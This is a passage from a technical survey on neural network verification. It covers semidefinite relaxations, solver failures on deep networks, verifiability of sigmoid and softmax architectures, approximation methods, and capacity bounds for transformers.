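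These networks were tiny and untrained, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger, trained ones. The usual solver also ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues write $P$ as $YY^{\mathsf T}$, where $Y$ has only two columns, and optimize over $Y$.

The smaller problem isn't convex, so the search can stop at a point that isn't optimal, where the value isn't a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a separate proof that the point is optimal. The two-column version found the optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape, and no wrong answer passed the check. However, the check is a semidefinite program as large as the original problem, so the method doesn't scale yet.

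### A case where order 2 is exact

Azuma and colleagues prove that order 2 gives the exact maximum for some networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. Their result requires each undecided ReLU to share inputs with at most one other undecided ReLU, so the undecided units form pairs and singles. In each pair, the shared inputs must enter both units through the same weighted sum, up to a factor. Whatever values the shared inputs take, the inputs that belong to only one unit must still be able to turn that unit on or off. The quantity we maximize must also depend on a pair's inputs only through the sums that its units use.

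Their example has four inputs between $-1$ and 1 and four units with pre-activations

$$\tfrac12u_1+u_2,\qquad-\tfrac12u_1+u_3,\qquad u_4,\qquad u_2+2.$$

The fourth unit is always on. The first two form a pair that shares $u_1$, and the third is unpaired. The output is the first unit plus twice the second, minus the third, plus the fourth. Its maximum is 6.5, at $u=(-1,1,1,-1)$, and the order-2 sum-of-squares bound is also 6.5.

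The proof treats the shared sum as a single number $t$. Once we fix $t$, the units of a pair no longer affect each other. Every state of a pair is then a weighted average of states at the two ends of the range of $t$, so any valid linear inequality for the pair is a sum of inequalities that each involve $t$ and only one of the units. Azuma and two coauthors had shown that inequalities for a single unit have certificates of order 2, and adding these certificates gives one for the pair. Order 1 would not be enough, because the paper describes the box with linear conditions.

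The theorem doesn't make these networks easier to verify, because the groups share no inputs and we could also find the exact maximum with at most four small linear programs per pair, one for each combination of on and off. The conditions also exclude most networks in use. In a fully connected layer, no unit has inputs of its own, so the theorem applies only if at most one unit is undecided. The theorem is valuable as a first exact result for units that interact. It is an open question whether order 2 is still exact when units share inputs in longer chains.

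### Why solvers fail on deeper networks

Most semidefinite programming software uses interior-point methods, which approach the solution through matrices that satisfy every constraint and are positive definite, meaning that $w^{\mathsf T}Pw>0$ for every nonzero $w$. If no such matrices exist, the solver can become unstable or fail to confirm that it has found the optimum. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that verification problems lose these matrices as networks get deeper.

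A single unit that is always off can prevent $P$ from being positive definite. Verifiers usually add lower and upper bounds on each unit's output $y$. If the upper bound is 0, the entry of $P$ for $y^2$ must be 0, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal can't be positive definite. Verifiers remove units whose computed upper bound is exactly 0, but a unit with a tiny positive bound $u$ stays, and its entry is at most $u^2$. If $u$ is 0.0001, the smallest eigenvalue of $P$, which measures how far the matrix is from losing positive definiteness, is at most $10^{-8}$. A deeper network has more units, so one of them is more likely to have a tiny bound.

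Ueda and colleagues used 512-bit arithmetic to measure the largest possible smallest eigenvalue in networks with 20 units per layer. For handwritten digits, the average fell from about $2\times10^{-5}$ with two hidden layers to $3.5\times10^{-9}$ with eight. With ten or more layers, it was zero up to numerical error. Standard benchmark networks with 100 units per layer also had values at or near zero, regardless of how they were trained.

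They then tested two existing order-1 semidefinite verifiers with ordinary precision. The table gives the share of 50 problems that each one solved at each depth. The last column is for the same relaxation without the bounds on the hidden units.

| Hidden layers | Original verifier | Layer-by-layer version | Without hidden-unit bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% |
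| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

In exact arithmetic, removing a constraint cannot tighten the bound. Removing the extra bounds here made the problem solvable and the resulting bound only slightly looser, because the ReLU conditions describe the network without them. Relaxing the ReLU equations instead, by allowing an error of 0.01, solved 78% of the problems with 12 layers but loosened the resulting bounds much more. The networks were narrow, and the improved method still failed on a third of the problems with 16 layers.

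### Semidefinite bounds against branching

The straight lines that branch and bound uses treat each ReLU separately. Semidefinite bounds also use the relations between units, which is why they do better than linear bounds on balls. Take $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ on the disc of radius 1. The usual lines give

$$\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1.$$

Since $\max(0,x)=\frac{x+|x|}2$, the constant only has to bound $\frac{|x_1|+|x_2|}2$. This expression reaches 1 at the corners of the square around the disc, but on the disc it is at most $\frac{\sqrt2}2$, or about 0.71. The improvement is the factor $\sqrt n$ from the previous section, with $n=2$.

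Chiu and colleagues derive such constants for whole layers by solving the dual of a semidefinite program by hand. This leaves one number per layer to adjust, so their verifier, SDP-CROWN, never solves a semidefinite program and runs almost like an ordinary linear-bound method. They compared it with a full semidefinite relaxation and three branching methods on 200 images per network. The table gives the share of images each method verified and its average time per image. The second column gives the share of images for which a search found no counterexample, which is the most any correct method can verify.

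| Network | No counterexample found | Full relaxation | SDP-CROWN | Best branching method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | 54% | 53% (0.3 hours) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) |
| Digits, small convolutional | 84.5% | too slow | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% (248 s) |
| Color images, 65,000 units | 72.5% | too slow | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (286 s) |

On the smallest network, the full relaxation verified nearly every image that could be verified. Branching also verified more images than SDP-CROWN, though it took about 70 times as long. On the larger networks, only SDP-CROWN came close to the upper limit. Chiu and colleagues consider full semidefinite relaxations impractical above about 10,000 units, even with the best current solvers.

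The test conditions favor the semidefinite approach, because the input sets are balls and Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. Even a crude method does well on such networks. Multiplying together a simple bound for each layer verified 47.5% of the color images in about a second, far more than any of the branching methods did.

When the inputs form a box, the usual lines are essentially the best possible for each ReLU taken separately, and combining them with branching solved most of the questions in the 2026 competition. Semidefinite bounds can still be tighter, as in the earlier example, where the semidefinite bound was 2 instead of $\frac73$. But a single split closed the same gap in that example with almost no computation.

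We could also combine the two approaches and start branching from a semidefinite bound. Ueda and colleagues point out that branching depends on the quality of the bound it starts from. But each case would need its own semidefinite program. The full relaxation took 0.3 hours on the smallest network, and at that rate 100 cases would take 30 hours.

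## Softmax, sigmoid and other functions that are not piecewise polynomial

Every method so far assumes that the network uses only additions, multiplications and comparisons. Most large language models also use exponentials, divisions and square roots, so we need a way to tell which architectures the description covers.

If each component of a network has a description by polynomial pieces and sign conditions, so does the whole network, because we can substitute one layer into the next. If a component has no such description, neither does the architecture in general, provided some choice of weights makes the network output that component alone. Networks with particular weights can still have one, because the non-polynomial terms can cancel. For example, the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ satisfies $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, so a network that outputs this sum is constant.

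We can show that some components are not piecewise polynomial by letting one input grow without limit. A function with finitely many polynomial pieces eventually follows a single polynomial, and if the function stays bounded, that polynomial is constant. The sigmoid is bounded and approaches 1 without reaching it, so it never becomes constant and is not piecewise polynomial.

| Component | What it computes | Polynomial pieces | Semi-algebraic |
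|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | $z$ if $z\ge0$, otherwise 0 or a small multiple of $z$ | yes | yes |
| Max-pooling | the largest of several numbers | yes | yes |
| Hard attention | the value with the highest score, or the average of tied values | yes | yes |
| Layer normalization | numbers minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation | no | yes |
| Sigmoid, tanh | $\sigma(z)$, $2\sigma(2z)-1$ | no | no |
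| GELU | $z$ times the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$ | no | no |
| SwiGLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ times another weighted sum | no | no |
| Softmax | $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ for scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ | no | no |

Layer normalization is the intermediate case. Applied to the pair $x$ and $-x$, it returns $y=x/\sqrt{x^2+\varepsilon}$ and $-y$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. As $x$ grows, $y$ also approaches 1 without reaching it, so the function isn't piecewise polynomial. But its graph is the set where $y^2(x^2+\varepsilon)=x^2$ and $xy\ge0$, which is semi-algebraic. Tarski's decision procedure therefore still works, and so does the encoding for sums of squares, with an extra variable for the square root. The linear programs and the limits on the degree of the pieces no longer apply.

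No such trick works for the sigmoid, because it is not semi-algebraic. If a semi-algebraic function of one variable approaches a limit as $x \to \infty$ without reaching it, the gap can't shrink faster than every power of $1/x$. The gap in the layer normalization example shrinks like $1/x^2$, while the sigmoid's shrinks like $e^{-x}$.

Llama 3 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025), two families of language models with public weights, use softmax attention, SwiGLU units, and a version of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. Softmax and SwiGLU keep these models from being semi-algebraic, but the normalization alone would not.

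### Deciding properties with exponentials

Tarski asked whether his theorem about the real numbers still holds if statements may also contain the exponential function. At least one property of sets defined with polynomials does carry over. Wilkie proved in 1996 that every set of real numbers we can define with polynomials and exponentials is a finite union of points and intervals (explained in Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*). A sigmoid network's output therefore crosses 1/2 only finitely many times along a line. The result fails if we also allow the sine function, because it has infinitely many separate zeros.

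But Wilkie's theorem doesn't give a decision procedure. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture says that if $n$ real numbers are linearly independent over the rational numbers, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least $n$ are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at them. For example, it would imply that $e$ and $e^e$ are algebraically independent. This matters for an algorithm because computing more digits of a number can prove that it is nonzero but can't prove that it is zero.

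Berarducci and Gallinaro show that, if the conjecture holds, every statement about the reals with exponentiation can be proved or disproved from a simple list of axioms. The main axioms say that $\exp$ is its own derivative, that $\exp(0)=1$, and that every nonempty bounded set we can define has a least upper bound. A computer could decide any statement by listing all proofs from the axioms until it found one for the statement or its negation. As of June 2026, decidability without the conjecture was still open.

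*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units is exactly as hard as Tarski's question. NLReLU is the function $\ln(\max(0,z)+1)$. One direction of the proof replaces each sigmoid unit $y=\sigma(z)$ with the equation $(e^z+1)\,y=e^z$ and treats the other units similarly, so a procedure for deciding statements with exponentials would also verify the network.

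In the other direction, we have to express multiplication and exponentials using only these units. A verification question asks whether suitable values exist, so it can run a unit backwards by asking for an $a$ with $\sigma(a)=x$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, this gives the logarithm:

$$\ln x=\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln(1+x).$$

At $x=\tfrac12$ the right side is $0-1.099+0.405=-0.693$, which is $\ln\tfrac12$. For positive numbers, $c=ab$ exactly when $\ln c=\ln a+\ln b$, so we can express multiplication using logarithms and addition. With products and logarithms we can express $\exp(1/(1+x^2))$, and Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding statements about this function is enough to answer Tarski's question.

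The second direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, we know that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but we don't know the converse. Isac and colleagues leave the converse for future work. Schaefer and colleagues note that training might be undecidable with such activation functions.

With a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, we don't need the conjecture. For example, substituting $t=e^{-x/6}$ turns $\sigma(x/2)$ and $\sigma(x/3)$ into $1/(1+t^3)$ and $1/(1+t^2)$, and Tarski's procedure applies to $t$. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) prove decidability this way in *Verisig* for rational weights and a box of inputs, but they require certain exponentials of the constants and of the box's sides to be rational. This excludes constants such as 1/2, because $e^{1/2}$ is irrational. The restriction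 is unnecessary when the constants and sides are fractions, because all the exponentials are then powers of $e^{1/D}$ for some integer $D$. This number is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, so computing enough digits always determines the sign of such a polynomial at $e^{1/D}$. The substitution fails with a second hidden layer, which puts $1/(1+t^3)$ inside another exponential.

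### Accepting an answer up to a tolerance

Exact verification is difficult when the output may touch its limit without crossing it. If we accept a small tolerance, the problem becomes decidable for all the usual activation functions.

Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any input. To check whether the output is always negative, we evaluate the network on a grid with spacing 0.001, with an error of at most 0.002 per evaluation. Every input is within 0.0005 of some grid point in each coordinate, so the exact outputs at the two points differ by at most 0.005. If every computed value is below $-0.007$, the exact output is negative for all inputs, which proves the property for the original network. Otherwise, some grid point has an exact output of at least $-0.009$, so the network comes within 0.01 of violating the property.

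The method may report a violation even when the property narrowly holds, for example when the largest output is $-0.005$. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, from about a million points for two inputs to about $10^{15}$ for five.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a tolerant version of verification is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, as exact verification is for ReLU networks. The tolerant problem is in NP because a single grid point is a short proof that the network comes close to a violation. The paper also cites Wurm's proofs that exact verification is ∃R-complete when the activation is a non-linear polynomial, and ∃R-hard for some other activations, including the Gaussian $e^{-z^2}$ and the arctangent.

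A running program uses numbers of limited precision, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. In principle we could check it by trying them all, even with softmax. But Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks with such numbers is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete.

### Enclosing a curve between polynomial pieces

Another way is to replace the sigmoid by a piecewise linear function $p$ and keep track of the error. We divide the interval from $-10$ to 10 into 20 pieces of width 1, join the points on the curve at the ends of each piece by a straight line, and make $p$ constant outside the interval. Then $|\sigma(z)-p(z)|\le0.012$ everywhere. With 200 pieces of width 0.1, the error is at most about 0.00012, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the width.

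To prove a property of the sigmoid network, we write each unit as $p(z)+r$ and treat $r$ as an extra input that can take any value within the error bound. If the property holds for all these values, it holds for the sigmoid network. A counterexample may use values of $r$ that never occur, so we have to test it on the sigmoid network.

For example, $\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1)$ is at most 0.245. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.25. With 20 pieces per sigmoid, the approximation of the difference reaches 0.231, and the errors from the two sigmoids add up to 0.024, so we can only prove a bound of 0.255. With 200 pieces we can prove 0.2452, which is enough. But each sigmoid then has 202 possible states, including the two constant ends, compared with two for a ReLU.

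GELU and the function $z\,\sigma(z)$ in SwiGLU are easier to enclose because both are close to the ReLU. GELU lies between $\max(0,z)-0.17$ and $\max(0,z)$, and $z\,\sigma(z)$ lies between $\max(0,z)-0.28$ and $\max(0,z)$. But SwiGLU multiplies this error by a second factor, so we also need to bound that factor.

Ivanov and colleagues compared a piecewise linear approximation, solved as a mixed-integer program, with an approach that avoids pieces. The sigmoid satisfies $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so we can compute $\sigma(z)$ by starting at $s=\tfrac12$ and following the equation

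$$\frac{ds}{dt}=z\,s(1-s)$$

from $t=0$ to $t=1$. The right side is a polynomial, and existing tools can enclose all solutions of such equations for a whole set of starting points. At similar levels of approximation, the mixed-integer program was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while that of the differential equations grew linearly.

Branch and bound also works for sigmoids, but the lines above and below the curve are harder to choose than for the ReLU. On $[-2,2]$, for example, the line joining the curve's endpoints is below the curve at $z=1$ and above it at $z=-1$, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) therefore tunes the lines during verification to get the tightest bound for each unit. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal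 Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) searches for good lines automatically.

Splitting a neuron's input range closes the gap between its upper and lower linear bounds for a ReLU but only narrows it for a sigmoid, so the search may never end if the network's output exactly reaches the limit being verified.

Splitting also helps little when the bounds start out very loose. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) reports this for a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 units that reads handwritten digits, and suggests that the cause may be that the network was not trained for robustness. The paper also questions an earlier result that counted 96 of 100 images as verified for the same network, because attacks had shown that at most 92 could be.

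### Counting labelings with exponentials

Exponentials also weaken the bounds on capacity. The proof of Warren's bound uses Bézout's theorem to limit the number of pieces in each intersection of boundaries. Karpinski and Macintyre showed in 1997 that we can use any other limit in its place. Suppose $s$ smooth functions of the input and the $k$ weights determine the label, and an intersection of up to $k$ boundaries, taken in general position, never has more than $B$ connected parts. The VC dimension is then at most

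$$2\log_2B+(16+2\log_2s)\,k.$$

For exponentials, $B$ comes from a theorem that Khovanskii published in 1991. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) state it in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. For $k$ equations of degree at most $D$ in $k$ variables and $q$ exponentials of linear functions, it allows at most

$$2^{q(q-1)/2}\,D^k\,(kD+1)^q$$

isolated solutions. Without exponentials, $q=0$ and this is Bézout's limit $D^k$.

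The main tool behind such bounds is Rolle's theorem, by which the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function. For example, if $c\ne0$, the derivative of $a+bx+ce^x$ is $b+ce^x$, which has at most one zero, so the original function has at most two. Khovanskii's formula also gives a bound of 2 here. In general, removing the exponentials one at a time makes the degrees grow quickly, which produces the factor $2^{q(q-1)/2}$. With ten exponentials in one variable and $D=1$, the formula gives a bound of $2^{55}$ zeros, or about $3.6\times10^{16}$, but repeated use of Rolle's theorem gives at most 11.

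After we take logarithms, the bound still has a $q^2$ term, where $q$ is the number of exponentials. In a network with $W$ weights and $U$ sigmoid units, each input adds $U$ exponentials, and the proof has to combine equations from up to $W$ inputs. So $q$ is about $WU$, and the bound on the VC dimension is of order $W^2U^2$, compared with $WU$ for ReLU networks. With the 881 weights and 64 hidden units of our earlier example, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 3.2 billion for sigmoid units and 56,000 for ReLUs.

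A second hidden layer puts exponentials inside exponentials, which Khovanskii's theorem doesn't allow. Karpinski and Macintyre therefore add variables. For $\sigma(w\,\sigma(ax+b)+c)$, we introduce $u$, $v$ and $y$ with

$$u\,(1+e^{-ax-b})=1,\qquad v=wu+c,\qquad y\,(1+e^{-v})=1.$$

Since $x$ is fixed, each exponent is linear in the variables.

### Transformers with softmax

Dooley and colleagues apply this method to transformers with softmax, layer normalization and arbitrary real weights. They replace each division and square root with new variables and polynomial equations, and treat the ReLUs as sign conditions. For a fixed architecture with input length $n$, each attention head uses one exponential for each pair of positions, so $q$ is of order $n^2$ and the VC dimension is $O(n^4)$. Doubling the input length multiplies this bound by 16, but adds only a constant to the bound for hard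 attention.

The true dependence on $n$ may be much weaker, because the best known lower bound is of order $n$. It comes from a transformer that can compute any symmetric yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, given a suitable positional encoding (the vectors that mark each position). A symmetric function depends only on how many bits are 1, so we can freely choose a label for each of the $n+1$ possible counts.

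The upper bound still proves that transformers can't compute certain functions. With six symbols instead of two, the number of ways to distribute $n$ positions among the symbols grows like $n^5$, which eventually exceeds any constant times $n^4$. Therefore, there are symmetric functions on six symbols that no transformer of fixed size can compute, even if we choose new weights for each input length. The counting argument doesn't identify such a function, and Dooley and colleagues point out that the functions it shows to exist may not be computable by any algorithm.

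These results also limit how much information a transformer can read from one real number. Even with exact arithmetic, it can't extract the $k$-th binary digit of an input number if $k$ grows faster than $n^4$.

### Replacing softmax for the analysis

Yang and colleagues replaced softmax with hard attention to prove their tighter bounds, because softmax contains a sigmoid. If two positions have scores 0 and $z$, softmax gives the second the weight $\sigma(z)$. An upper bound on the capacity of hard-attention transformers therefore doesn't apply to softmax transformers.

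Hard-attention constructions transfer to softmax more easily. If we multiply all the scores by a large number, softmax puts nearly all its weight on the highest score. So if a hard-attention transformer shatters a finite set of inputs, a softmax transformer of the same shape shatters it too, provided no scores tie for highest and no output lies exactly on the boundary between labels.

We can measure how much replacing softmax with hard attention changes a particular trained model. Suppose one of 1,000 positions has the highest score, and every other score is lower by at least $g$. Softmax then gives the other positions a total weight of at most $999e^{-g}$. If $g=10$, this is 0.045, so when all values lie between $-1$ and 1, the head's output changes by at most 0.09. If $g=20$, it changes by at most about 0.000004. But if the top two scores differ by only 0.01, softmax nearly averages the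 values at those positions, while hard attention returns only one of them. A property we prove for the hard-attention version therefore carries over to the original only on inputs where the gaps are large enough, and only if it holds with enough margin to allow for the error from every layer.

ReLU attention is a different function from softmax attention. For the scores 2 and 1, softmax gives the weights 0.73 and 0.27, while ReLU attention gives 2 and 1. These weights don't add up to 1, and multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't bring the two functions closer. So a theorem that ReLU attention is a cubic spline describes a softmax model only by analogy. Lai, Lim and Liu cite evidence that ReLU may work at least as well as softmax in transformers. The theorem applies directly to a transformer trained with ReLU attention from the start, as long as it has no normalization layers.
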